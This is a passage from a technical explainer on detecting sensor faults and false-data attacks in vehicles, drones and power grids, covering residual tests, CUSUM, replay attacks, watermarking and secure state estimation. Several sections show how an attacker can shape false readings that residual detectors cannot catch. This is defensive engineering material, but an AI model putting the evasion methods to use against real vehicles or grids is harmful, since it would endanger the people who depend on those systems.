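Here P is the covariance matrix of the predicted state, C converts a state into the readings it should produce, and R is the covariance matrix of the sensor noise. The statistic becomes g = rᵀS⁻¹r, and the 1 per cent limit rises to 9.21 for two measurements and 11.34 for three.

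The matrix is needed because some residuals should move together. Suppose two speed sensors each have a noise variance of 0.2, and the prediction they share has a variance of 0.8. Each residual then has a variance of 1, and if the prediction is too low, both residuals will tend to be positive. Residuals of +1 and +1 give g = 1.1, which is within the limit. Residuals of +1 and −1 are just as large but give g = 10, which exceeds the limit, because an error in the shared prediction cannot push the two residuals in opposite directions.

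Autopilots use this test to decide which readings to accept. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes how PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, runs the test with an extended Kalman filter, the version for nonlinear systems. PX4 divides the test value by its limit and ignores the reading if the ratio is above 1. If it ignores a sensor for long enough, it treats the sensor as faulty or under attack.

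Counting the rejections is important because a filter's uncertainty grows while it rejects a sensor's readings. In the speed example, each rejected reading adds 0.0324 to S. If the bias stays at 2.0 m/s and the prediction stays accurate, the filter rejects the first 11 biased readings. At the twelfth reading, S has grown to 0.61 and g has fallen to 6.60, so the filter accepts the biased reading and shifts its estimate towards it.

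### Slow drift and the cumulative sum

A slow drift can pass the test at every step, because the filter corrects its estimate towards each slightly wrong reading and then predicts from there. The residual shows only the part of the error that the filter has not yet absorbed. If a sensor drifts by 0.1 m/s every second, the average residual levels off at 0.1 / 0.36 = 0.28 m/s, however long the drift continues. Noise then pushes g over 6.63 in only about 2 per cent of readings, compared with 1 per cent when the sensor is healthy.

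The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small residuals until they become conspicuous. After each reading, the software updates a running total c:

c = max(0, c + r − b)

The designer chooses the allowance b, a small constant, so that the total tends to fall when the data are good, then sets the alarm threshold based on the false alarm rate they want (*Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks*, 2016). A second total, with the sign of r reversed, detects drifts in the other direction.

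The table shows the drifting sensor with b = 0.15 and a CUSUM threshold of 4.0, leaving out the noise to make the pattern clear.

| Seconds of drift | Error in reading (m/s) | Error in estimate (m/s) | Residual (m/s) | g (limit 6.63) | CUSUM (limit 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
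| 20 | 2.0 | 1.82 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 2.11 |
| 35 | 3.5 | 3.32 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 4.03 |

The CUSUM raises the alarm after 35 seconds, while g never gets near its limit. With normal noise and a healthy sensor, the two totals together would give about one false alarm in 660 readings, compared with one in 100 for the single-reading test.

However, the car's speed estimate is already 3.3 m/s wrong by the time the alarm sounds. A drift slower than about 0.05 m/s per second would leave an average residual smaller than b, so the total would keep falling back to zero. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the same weakness in drones, where residual detectors respond well to a sudden offset but can miss a slow bias until it is large enough to affect the state estimate.

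Another approach uses only the sign of a difference. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) records whether each test value is above or below a reference point and checks whether values fall on each side at the expected rate. In the drifting example, about 71 per cent of the residuals would be positive instead of 50 per cent.

### Finding the bad sensor

A bad reading that the filter has accepted shifts the estimate, which can make the residuals of healthy sensors grow too.

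One way to isolate the fault is to use parity relations. These are equations that combine measurements so that the true values cancel out, leaving roughly zero when every sensor is right. A car with a satellite receiver, a wheel-speed sensor and an accelerometer has three of them. The change in satellite position should match the distance calculated from wheel speed. The change in wheel speed should match the measured acceleration, and so should the change in speed calculated from successive satellite positions. Each relation leaves out one sensor, so a sudden jump in one sensor breaks the other two relations:

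| Sensor that jumps | Position and wheel speed | Wheel speed and acceleration | Position and acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Broken | Holds | Broken |
| Wheel-speed sensor | Broken | Broken | Holds |
| Accelerometer | Holds | Broken | Broken |

The first relation can also reveal a wheel-speed bias that was present from the start. If the wheel sensor always reads 2.0 m/s too high, the calculated distance exceeds the change in position by 2 metres every second. The other two relations still hold, because a constant bias does not affect changes in speed. A satellite position that drifts backward by 2 metres every second would produce the same pattern. The car would need another measurement, such as speed from radar, to tell the two faults apart.

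A bank of observers uses several filters to identify a failed sensor. An observer is a program, such as a Kalman filter, that estimates the system's state from a model and measurements. With four sensors, the machine runs four filters, each of which leaves out a different sensor. If sensor 3 fails, the three filters that use it develop large residuals, and the one that leaves it out does not. The machine can then continue with that filter's estimate.

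This works only if the remaining sensors provide enough information to estimate the state and show that the bad sensor's readings are inconsistent with it. It also takes a lot more computation when more than one sensor may fail. A machine with six sensors needs six filters to isolate one fault, but 15 to cover every pair.

### What a threshold costs

A false alarm probability of 1 per cent applies to each reading, so a test run on 100 readings a second will raise about one false alarm every second.

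Suppose the designer will accept one false alarm per 1,000 hours. At 100 readings per second, the sensor takes 360 million readings in that time, so the false-alarm probability per reading has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. For one independent Gaussian measurement, this raises the threshold on g from 6.63 to about 35. The residual must then reach 5.9 standard deviations, or 3.0 m/s in the speed example. The sudden 2.0 m/s bias would no longer raise an alarm, because its g is 16.

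Requiring several large residuals in a row makes the test more sensitive for the same false alarm rate. If the noise in successive readings is independent, three in a row above a threshold of about 10 are as rare as one above 35. This delays detection by only a few hundredths of a second at this sampling rate, and the 2.0 m/s bias is again large enough to detect. The calculation does not hold if one disturbance affects many readings in succession.

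The figure of 35 also depends on the Gaussian curve being accurate far out in its tails, which is hard to confirm by testing. Real sensors often produce more extreme errors than the curve predicts. If one reading in 100,000 has a harmless glitch large enough to cross the threshold, the machine will raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

Even one false alarm per 1,000 hours can be too many if real faults are rare. If real faults occur once in 10,000 hours and the detector catches 99 per cent of them, it will raise about 10 false alarms and 0.99 real ones in that time, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real. Catching every fault would barely change this share. To make half the alarms real, the designer would have to cut false alarms to about the rate of real faults, one per 10,000 hours.

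### Physics-based detectors for drones and rovers

Security researchers have used the same methods to look for attacks on robotic vehicles. They often describe the model as a set of physical invariants, which Akowuah and Kong define as properties that always hold for a physical system because its state follows physical laws.

*Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, the control-invariant method. They recorded a vehicle's commands and movements on ordinary missions, then fitted a linear model that predicted how it would respond to a command. For one of their drones, the fit stabilized after about five missions. During operation, a small program added to the vehicle's control software summed the squared differences between the predicted and measured responses over a window of a few seconds. It raised an alarm if their average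 crossed a threshold, and otherwise reset the total to zero when the window ended.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on 11 setups, using four real vehicles and several simulated ones. It gave no false alarms in 20 normal missions per setup. In another 20 missions per setup, it caught every attack, in 0.2 seconds on average. Disrupted readings from a drone's inertial sensor took 0.1 seconds to detect, and false satellite positions on a rover took 0.6 seconds.

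These are good results, but 20 missions is a small sample. A vehicle that had a false alarm on one mission in seven would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 missions without any. The researchers simulated the attacks by changing values in software, so the tests do not show how well a real attacker could control a sensor from outside.

In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) replaced the linear model with the nonlinear equations of motion, 12 of them for a four-rotor drone, and estimated unknown values such as the thrust factor from flight data. They also replaced the window with a CUSUM of the residuals' absolute values, which can keep accumulating evidence of a weak attack that resetting a window would discard.

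Quinonez and colleagues compared SAVIOR with their version of the 2018 method on a drone. SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2 per cent, while the older method had a false alarm rate of about 40 per cent at the same detection rate. SAVIOR detected false satellite positions after 0.2 seconds and used about 5 per cent of the drone's processor time. The improvement is large, although the researchers ran both sides of the comparison themselves. A false alarm rate of 2 per cent would be far too high for routine use if it applied to each reading.

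Later systems also respond to the attacks they detect. *SpecGuard* (2024) combines a detector, a program that diagnoses which sensors an attacker has compromised, and a learned controller that takes over after an attack. Its developers deployed it on a real drone and a real rover. It reconstructed the vehicle's state without relying on the compromised sensors, with about a third of the error of ordinary sensor fusion or noise removal. The developers relied on their earlier work for the accuracy of the detector and the diagnosis, and did not measure it again.

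### Learning what normal looks like

When a machine has no good equations of motion, or too many signals to relate by hand, a program can learn its normal behaviour from recorded data. One common design predicts the next readings from the previous ones. Another, the autoencoder, compresses a stretch of data into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the original from them. An autoencoder trained on healthy data should reconstruct healthy data well and unfamiliar data badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a residual. These programs can be small enough to run on the machine itself. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (Tufekci and Tunc, 2026) puts one on a drone's mission computer to check both sensor data and commands.

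Researchers have tested a learned detector at sea on an underwater glider, a crewless winged vehicle that sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy. According to the University of York's *Identifying sensing deviations*, they trained the detector on 100,000 samples of normal operation, tuned it on another 100,000, and used 43,000 to test it on seven kinds of anomaly.

The detector consists of three neural networks trained together. An encoder compresses the data into a short code, and a generator turns codes back into data. A discriminator learns to distinguish real data paired with the encoder's codes from generated data paired with the codes that produced them. The anomaly score combines the reconstruction error with a measure taken from the discriminator.

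The University of York's *Verification of sensing requirements* reports the results of the field test, which lasted 19 days off Mallorca in July 2021. The team removed the glider's right wing, put it back and then removed the left one. They also moved its balancing weights and set its battery in the wrong position. The score rose clearly when either wing was missing and was fairly high during the other faults.

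But the score was also high at the start of the test, when the glider was healthy. The team had set it to dive at pitch angles of 30 and 18 degrees, which were absent from the training data. A high score could therefore mean a lost wing or an unfamiliar dive angle. The test shows that the method can detect large changes on a real vehicle. It used one glider and deliberate mechanical faults, so it provides little evidence about small sensor errors or the false alarm rate over years of use.

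*General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* (Yang, Lembke and colleagues, 2023) tests another glider detector on data from four deployments and compares its results with the pilots' logs. It also simulates live detection, using only the limited data that a glider can transmit when it surfaces.

It is unclear whether complex learned detectors outperform simple ones. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) lists published scores on the UCR archive, a collection of single-sensor recordings with realistic artificial anomalies. Three well-known deep-learning detectors scored between 19.0 and 27.6, while the other five methods scored between 41.6 and 72.8. The paper argues that better use of deep models can improve their results, but the best performers it reports on another benchmark included a plain autoencoder and DLinear, a linear model, both of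 which typically took about a second to train and run.

*Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reviews similar findings that simple models consistently beat elaborate ones once researchers corrected flaws in the evaluations. A reconstruction method based on principal component analysis, which describes many signals with a few weighted sums, beat both kinds of model.

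Flawed benchmarks had made the complex models look better than they were. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) cites an argument by Wu and Keogh that many common test sets contain anomalies so obvious that one line of code can find them. Success on such data does not show that a complex model is needed. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) recommends that every future evaluation include strong linear methods and test data with richer patterns over time.

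Most of this evidence comes from recordings of other kinds of equipment, and a drone manoeuvring in wind may produce patterns that a linear model cannot capture. A developer should still try the simple method first, because it needs less computation and its alarms are easier to explain.

### When the model is wrong

All these methods assume that the model is right. A residual shows only that the model and the measurement disagree, and the error may be in the model.

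Suppose the speed model assumes the car's mass is 1,500 kg, but passengers and luggage bring it to 1,900 kg. An engine force that should accelerate the car at 2.0 m/s² now produces only 1.58 m/s². Every second, the speed falls another 0.42 m/s below the prediction. With the settings used earlier, the CUSUM for negative residuals raises an alarm in the sixth second, even though every sensor is accurate. Worn tyres have a similar effect on a model that converts wheel rotations into distance.

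Wind can also cause false alarms on a drone. When Quinonez and colleagues simulated a sudden increase in wind, SAVIOR raised false alarms because its model did not include the extra force. Adding a wind sensor to the simulation helped avoid them, but the researchers could not check this outdoors because their real flights took place without significant wind. Choi and colleagues found only small residuals in winds up to 25 m/s and a sharp rise at 30 m/s, but they tested only one type of manoeuvre.

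Damage to the machine can also look like bad data. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) compares detectors on real drone flights in which the fault was a chipped propeller blade. The motion sensors were working, and the unusual data accurately recorded the damage. A monitor that discarded those readings as corrupt would lose its evidence of the fault. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) uses a learned detector to compare satellite positions with a car's own motion sensors. It warns that poor synchronisation can produce residuals when there is no attack, and that a new vehicle or a different set of sensors may require recalibration.

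The simplest remedy is to increase the model uncertainty that the filter assumes, but this makes real faults harder to find. If the designer raises the model's standard deviation from 0.18 to 0.42 m/s to allow for the heavy car, the gain rises from 0.36 to about 0.64. The filter then follows its sensors more closely, including any that drift. The drift of 0.1 m/s per second would leave an average residual of 0.16 m/s instead of 0.28, barely above the CUSUM's allowance of 0.15.

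A better remedy is to improve the model. Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a separate model for each expected load. The filter can also estimate the mass or the wind as part of the state, although a sensor fault may then appear in the estimates as a change in mass or wind.

Comparing different kinds of residual can help distinguish a wrong model from a bad sensor. Some predictions depend on forces, such as how quickly an engine command will accelerate a car. Others depend only on geometry, such as the rule that a change in position equals speed multiplied by time, and hold whatever the load or the wind. If a gust pushes a drone sideways, its accelerometer and satellite receiver should both record the movement, so their readings match each other and differ only from the prediction based on motor commands. A faulty accelerometer's readings would also differ from the receiver's.

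This comparison needs enough independent sensors, and each relation still needs a tolerance, which an attacker can try to exploit.

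## False data that passes the consistency tests

The tests described so far detect disagreement between measurements, or between a measurement and a model. A broken sensor usually causes disagreement because its errors are unrelated to the other sensors' readings. But an attacker who controls several sensors can choose false readings that agree with one another. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that the right combination of false readings can introduce an error of any size without triggering the standard test for bad data.

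The result comes from work on power grids rather than autonomous vehicles, but it holds for any linear system that calculates its state from more measurements than it needs.

### Shifting all the readings together

A grid's control centre collects readings from meters and uses them to estimate the state of the grid, mainly the voltage angles at its junctions. Liu and colleagues' longer article of 2011 uses a simplified linear model:

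z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n state variables, and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H converts a state into the readings it should produce. The software calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight (W) to the more accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if the residual's magnitude (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold.

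Now suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some list c, the estimate shifts by exactly c and the residual does not change. The proof takes two lines:

New estimate: (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

New residual: (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false amounts added to the readings match the changes that uncompromised meters would have shown if the state had changed by c. A tighter threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that accepts the original readings also accepts the falsified ones.

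For example, if three sensors measure the same distance, H is a column of three ones. If the sensors are equally accurate, the best fit is the mean of their readings.

| Readings (m) | Estimate (m) | Residuals (m) | Length of residual (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 (honest) | 10.0 | +0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.14 |
| 15.1, 14.9, 15.0 (5 added to all) | 15.0 | +0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.14 |
| 15.1, 9.9, 10.0 (5 added to one) | 11.7 | +3.4, −1.8, −1.7 | 4.21 |
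| 15.1, 14.9, 10.0 (5 added to two) | 13.3 | +1.8, +1.6, −3.3 | 4.09 |

Adding 5 to every reading leaves the residual unchanged, but adding 5 to only one or two of them makes it about 30 times its normal length.

The last row also shows the effect of protecting one sensor. If the attacker cannot alter the third sensor, its false amount must be zero. Every entry of Hc is the same number here, so c must be zero and the perfect attack is impossible. However, the alarm alone does not identify which sensors are wrong. A majority vote would exclude the third sensor, which is the correct one, so the software has to know which sensor is protected and trust it over the other two.

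Liu and colleagues proved that in a system with m sensors and n state variables, an attacker who controls more than m − n sensors can always construct an attack that leaves the residual unchanged. The defender therefore has to protect at least n sensors, and these must be able to determine the whole state without the others. For example, protecting only a drone's altimeter is not enough, because it fixes just one of the three coordinates of the drone's position.

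Having many meters gives little protection by itself. In a simulated test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues needed to alter only 10 meters in most cases to give one chosen state variable a specific false value. Most meters respond only to a nearby part of the grid, so most of the 1,122 readings did not depend on that variable.

Liu and colleagues also describe obstacles to an attack. The attacker needs the grid's current layout, which normally only the control centre has and which changes often because of maintenance and outages. Many meters are in guarded substations. The linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, so an attack based on it may have a limited effect. Experienced operators may also notice something looks wrong.

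Some of these obstacles are smaller for autonomous machines. A drone has no operator watching its state estimate, and its layout does not change from day to day. An attacker may also be able to buy the same model and study it.

### When the system moves

The grid test examines one moment at a time. Using the model's predictions over time makes an attack much harder. If the readings from three position sensors on a robot all jump by 5 metres in a tenth of a second, they still agree with one another, but the robot cannot have moved that far.

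*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) shows exactly which attacks are undetectable. It calls a monitor static if it checks each moment separately and dynamic if it also uses the equations that connect one moment to the next. A dynamic monitor can detect attacks that a static one cannot, and may need fewer measurements to do so, according to *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011). But neither kind can detect an attack if the resulting sensor record is identical to one that normal operation could have produced from some starting state.

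An attacker could add 1 m/s to a car's speed readings and add 1 metre to its position readings after one second, 2 metres after two seconds and so on. The readings would then match those of a car that was going 1 m/s faster from the start. The change in position would still match the speed, and the change in speed would still match the acceleration. This is the same as the grid attack, except that the false part of the state has to change over time according to the car's equations of motion. If c is the false part of the state at step 0, A is the matrix that advances the state by one step and C converts a state into readings, the false amounts in the readings at step t are CAᵗc.

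However, a filter that was already running would have predicted the old speed, so the extra 1 m/s would produce a residual when the attack began. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume that the monitor does not know the starting state. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) studies how the set of undetectable attacks changes when the monitor has some information about that state.

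An attacker can avoid the sudden start by introducing the error slowly, choosing each false reading so that the residual stays just below the limit. A drifting sensor can pass the residual test in the same way by accident, as shown earlier. This slow bias is, strictly speaking, detectable because the record differs slightly from a normal one, but the difference stays within the tolerance that the designer must allow for noise.

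In some machines, a tiny disturbance can become dangerous if an attacker hides it from the controller. For example, a balancing robot's tilt might grow by 10 per cent at every control step unless the controller corrects it. An attacker nudges the robot by a thousandth of a degree and then subtracts the resulting tilt from the sensor readings. The controller therefore doesn't correct the tilt, which reaches about 14 degrees after 100 steps while the readings still show an upright robot. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, analysed this kind of attack on a system with a Kalman filter and a failure detector. The attack works only if the system has an unstable motion, like the robot's tilt, and the attacker controls the sensors that would reveal it.

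Attacks on commands can also be hard to detect. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) describes a zero-dynamics attack as one in which the attacker changes the commands to the motors or valves without producing a response at the sensors. In a covert attack, the commands do cause a response, but the attacker also controls the sensor readings and subtracts the response from them.

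### Replaying old readings

The simplest way to fake believable sensor data is to copy real data. In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor readings during steady operation, then feeds the recording to the controller while interfering with the machine. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to burglars playing an old security video during a break-in.

The recording passes the residual test because it came from the same machine doing the same job, so its noise is real and its values relate to one another as the model predicts. The controller calculates its commands from the readings, so during the replay it issues much the same commands as it did when the attacker made the recording. There may be a mismatch when the replay begins, but in a stable system it soon fades.

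Replaying recorded sensor data works best against a machine in a steady state, such as a ship holding its course or a drone hovering. A car in city traffic rarely repeats the same movements, so a recording of an earlier left turn will not match its current steering commands.

Cryptography can stop some replays. If each sensor signs its messages and includes a counter, the receiver can reject old messages. This protects the link between the sensor and the computer, but a sensor that is fed a false signal will still sign the false reading and add a fresh counter. Pasqualetti and colleagues argue more broadly that cryptographic methods do not check whether the measurements fit the physical process, and fail against insiders with legitimate access.

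### How much must the attacker know and control?

Pasqualetti and colleagues assume that the system is linear and that the attacker knows its equations, knows its complete state at every moment, and has unlimited computing power. All of these assumptions are open to objection, some more than others.

Most attackers know less than that. But a replay requires hardly any knowledge of the model, and an attacker with a drone of the same type could fit a usable model from a few ordinary missions, as Choi and colleagues did. Designers should not rely on the equations staying secret.

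The need for access to the sensors is a better obstacle to an attacker. In the three-sensor example, the attacker has to alter all three, which is hard if they use different physical principles and separate wiring, but easier if they share a weakness. One forged satellite signal can corrupt the readings of every satellite navigation receiver on a vehicle at once, so three receivers may be no more secure than one.

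An attacker who uses a linear model of a nonlinear machine will make errors that appear in the residuals. The defender's model has errors too, however, so the alarm threshold has to leave room for them. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that an attack which is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it, and that noise gives the attacker more ways to avoid detection.

*Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* describes attackers by what they know about the system, what data they can read and what data they can change. A replay attacker has to read and change data but needs little knowledge of the system, whereas a zero-dynamics attacker needs an accurate model of it. The paper illustrates replay, zero-dynamics and bias attacks on a real set of four water tanks controlled over a wireless network.

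The theory is probably most useful during design, when engineers can use it to work out which combinations of sensors an attacker would have to control, and therefore where a protected or different sensor would help most. It cannot be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

### Watermarking the commands

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence against replay in 2009. The controller adds a small, secret, random signal, called a physical watermark, to its commands. The machine's response to the watermark appears in live sensor readings. Replayed readings don't match the current watermark because they were recorded when the controller was using an old one.

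Suppose a car's cruise control adds a push of either +0.2 or −0.2 m/s² to its command every second, chosen at random. The software checks for the response in four steps:

1. It takes the change in the speed reading over that second.
2. It subtracts the change that the ordinary command should have caused, which leaves the response to the push plus noise.
3. It reverses the sign of the result if the push was negative.
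4. It averages the results over many seconds.

The average settles near 0.2 m/s with live readings but near zero with a recording, because the recorded pushes match the new ones only half the time. The software can therefore raise an alarm if the average falls below 0.1 m/s.

Noise makes this slow. With the sensor and model noise from the earlier speed example, each result has a standard deviation of about 0.59 m/s, roughly three times the response. After 100 seconds, the test would still be wrong about 5 per cent of the time in either direction. After 400 seconds, it would be wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but the car could have an accident before then.

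A stronger watermark works faster. With pushes of 0.5 m/s² and the alarm limit raised to 0.25 m/s, the test would reach the same false alarm rate after 64 seconds. However, stronger pushes make the ride less comfortable and increase wear. Mo and Sinopoli measured this loss of performance with a common standard for controllers, which adds up the squares of the machine's deviations from its target and of the control effort. The watermark increases this sum in proportion to the square of the push. The stronger watermark therefore makes detection 6.25 times faster but adds 6.25 times as much to the sum.

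Later work has tried to improve the trade-off between control and detection. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, extended the analysis of such attacks and their countermeasures for industrial control systems. Liu, Yan and colleagues, in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, use optimisation to choose a watermark that balances the two, and give a procedure for systems with unknown parameters. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for* (2024) describes a watermark made from the controller's state estimate with a random delay, and applies it to a temperature-control example.

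Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passive detectors, which only observe the system, can fail against an attacker who knows the model and has access to some of the inputs and outputs. They say the defender should therefore act on the system to expose the attack, for example by adding a watermark. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved, however, that in the worst case a monitor that injects its own signals can detect no attack that a passive one would miss, even if the attacker does not know the signals.

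The two positions are compatible because they concern different attackers. A replay attacker removes the watermark by replacing the live readings, but an attacker who adds a false amount to the live readings leaves it in place. If the cruise control's speed sensor reads 2 m/s too high, its readings still rise and fall with every push, and the average remains at 0.2 m/s. The covert attack on commands also keeps the live readings, subtracting only the effect of the attacker's own interference. The negative result holds because responses in a linear system add up.

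Watermarking is therefore a good check that the readings are current and come from this machine. It says little about whether they are accurate.

### Recovering the state despite bad sensors

A machine that detects false data still lacks a trustworthy estimate of its state. Secure state estimation aims to calculate the correct state even when some sensors give false readings. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012; journal version 2014), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi established when this is possible.

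A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state completely. When an attacker controls at most q unknown sensors, and these stay the same during the calculation, the software can recover the state if and only if the system remains observable after the removal of any 2q sensors. *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) states the condition in this form. The false amounts can be of any size and follow any pattern.

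The condition involves 2q sensors, even though only q are bad, because the software must choose between competing explanations of the same readings. Suppose two different states both fit the readings, each on the assumption that some group of q sensors is corrupted. Together, the two groups contain at most 2q sensors. All the other sensors are correct under both explanations, so they must give the same readings in both states. This is impossible if those remaining sensors are enough to determine the state. If they are not, an attacker could exploit the ambiguity.

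The three distance sensors meet the condition for q = 1, because removing any two leaves one sensor, which is enough to measure the distance. They fail it for q = 2, because the condition then involves removing four sensors and there are only three. The table uses the same readings as before, with a true distance of 10.0 metres.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Readings (m) | Can software detect the attack? | Can it recover the distance? |
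|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1, 9.9, 10.0 | Yes | Yes, because only the last two agree |
| 2 | 15.1, 14.9, 10.0 | Yes | No, because the liars are in the majority |
| 3 | 15.1, 14.9, 15.0 | No | No |

*On Redundant Observability* (2018) shows that, in general, a system that stays observable after losing any 2q sensors can detect attacks on up to 2q sensors and correct attacks on up to q. To remain undetectable, an attacker must therefore compromise at least 2q + 1 sensors. Pasqualetti and colleagues found the same relation from the attacker's side, showing that a set of k attackers that no monitor can identify exists only if a set of at most 2k attackers can go undetected.

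For identical sensors, this condition is the 2f + 1 rule given earlier for the median. It is more useful when the sensors measure different things, because the total number of sensors can then be misleading. A car with five sensors, two for position and three for speed, cannot tolerate false data from even one position sensor. Removing both position sensors leaves only speed measurements, which are not enough to determine where the car is. With three position sensors and two speed sensors, the car can tolerate an attack on any one sensor. At least one position sensor remains after any two sensors are removed, and its successive readings also give the speed.

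A bank of observers can find the state by trying every possible set of bad sensors, but with 20 sensors of which five are bad there are 15,504 sets. Fawzi and colleagues used a quicker method based on compressed sensing, which recovers a signal by assuming that most entries in a list are zero. Here the entries are the false amounts added to the readings, which are zero for every uncorrupted sensor. The method finds the state that minimizes the sum of the sensors' absolute errors. Because the errors are not squared, one huge error does not dominate. For the readings 15.1, 9.9 and 10.0 this gives the median, 10.0, while least squares gives 11.7. The method can fail in some cases that the full search would solve.

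Fawzi and colleagues also showed that if any controller could stabilise the machine despite the attacks on its sensors, then software can also recover the machine's state. A designer can therefore build a resilient estimator first and attach a standard controller to it.

The assumptions matter here as much as they did for the attacks. Fawzi and colleagues assume that the set of bad sensors stays fixed because taking over a sensor takes much longer than the calculation. This is reasonable for a hacker, but less so for a moving source of interference that affects one sensor after another. Their basic model has no noise, so recovery is exact. With noise, an attacker can still shift the estimate slightly by staying within the normal errors. The estimator in *On Redundant Observability* allows for noise of limited size. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks*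 (2020) extends the approach to some nonlinear systems, again requiring the total number of sensors to be more than twice the number under attack.

The hardest assumption to justify is q. The readings don't show how many sensors an attacker controls, and if the designer allows for only one when the attacker controls two, the software may report the attacker's value with high confidence.

### Judging a detector against an adaptive attacker

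Researchers often evaluate a detector by running a set of attacks and counting how many it catches, so the result depends on which attacks they chose. An adaptive attacker studies the detector first and then chooses an attack it will miss. A perfect score against large, sudden errors is therefore little evidence that the detector will catch an adaptive attacker.

In 2016, David Urbina and colleagues proposed a better measure, the amount of harm an attacker can do without setting off the alarm. They compared detectors at the same false alarm rate. Fixing the rate is essential because any detector can limit the harm by raising alarms constantly.

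For example, whenever the speed filter from the previous section accepts a reading, it moves its estimate by 0.36 of the residual. Suppose the attacker knows the filter's prediction and can set every reading exactly. The CUSUM described earlier has a false alarm about once in 660 readings. A test on single readings has the same rate if its limit on g is about 10, which allows residuals of up to 1.59 m/s. Each test would permit the following maximum error in the speed estimate.

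| Duration of attack | Single-reading test (m/s) | CUSUM (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 seconds | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 60 seconds | 34 | 4.7 |

The single-reading test checks each reading separately, so the attacker can use the full tolerance every second. With the CUSUM, the attacker can use the limit of 4.0 only once, and after that only the allowance of 0.15 m/s per reading. The CUSUM is therefore far better against a long attack but worse in the first second. The choice depends on how quickly a wrong speed becomes dangerous, and many designers would use both. A range check would also stop an error long before it reached 34 m/s.

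Neither column levels off. As long as the detector tolerates some disagreement and has no independent reference, a patient attacker can keep adding to the error.

*AVMON* (Abdo, Malek and colleagues, VehicleSec 2024) examines this problem in detectors that use a physical model of a car or drone. It finds that an inaccurate model forces the designer to set a loose threshold, which lets attackers introduce larger errors without being detected. Models are least accurate when the vehicle turns sharply or stops and starts. In one test on a closed track, a standard extended Kalman filter was wrong by 1.8 metres on average and by 8.9 metres at worst. Tuning the filter's settings reduced the average error to 1.1 metres. Adding a neural network that learned to predict the filter's remaining errors reduced it to 0.16 metres, with a maximum of 0.49 metres.

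The better predictions allowed a tighter threshold. On a ground vehicle, AVMON detected false position shifts of every size that Abdo and colleagues tried, while SAVIOR, the detector they compared it with, missed shifts of less than about 5 metres. On a drone, SAVIOR would have had a false alarm rate of over 30 per cent if set to match AVMON's sensitivity, compared with less than 1 per cent for AVMON.

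These numbers warrant some caution because in both papers the new method wins on tests that its inventors designed and ran. SAVIOR's own developers had reported a false alarm rate below 2 per cent. Different vehicles, routes and settings can explain a large part of the gap, and an independent comparison would be more informative than either paper's.

Abdo and colleagues also tested attacks that stayed just below the threshold. They found that AVMON reduced the deviation these attacks could cause, but acknowledge that it "only prolongs the duration needed" to reach a given error. They suggest using the extra time for an occasional independent check, such as a position measured by roadside equipment. This seems right, since an outside measurement can limit the total error, which a better prediction cannot do. Like other learned detectors, the neural network may also do worse in conditions absent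 from its training data.

Recent mathematical work gives firmer guarantees, but for narrower classes of attack. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, compare each new measurement with an average of the most recent ones, weighted using the system's equations. Their method requires only an upper limit on the size of the noise and the assumption that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer. It does not require knowledge of the attacker's strategy or the exact distribution of the noise. In simulations it performed about as well as an optimal form of CUSUM.

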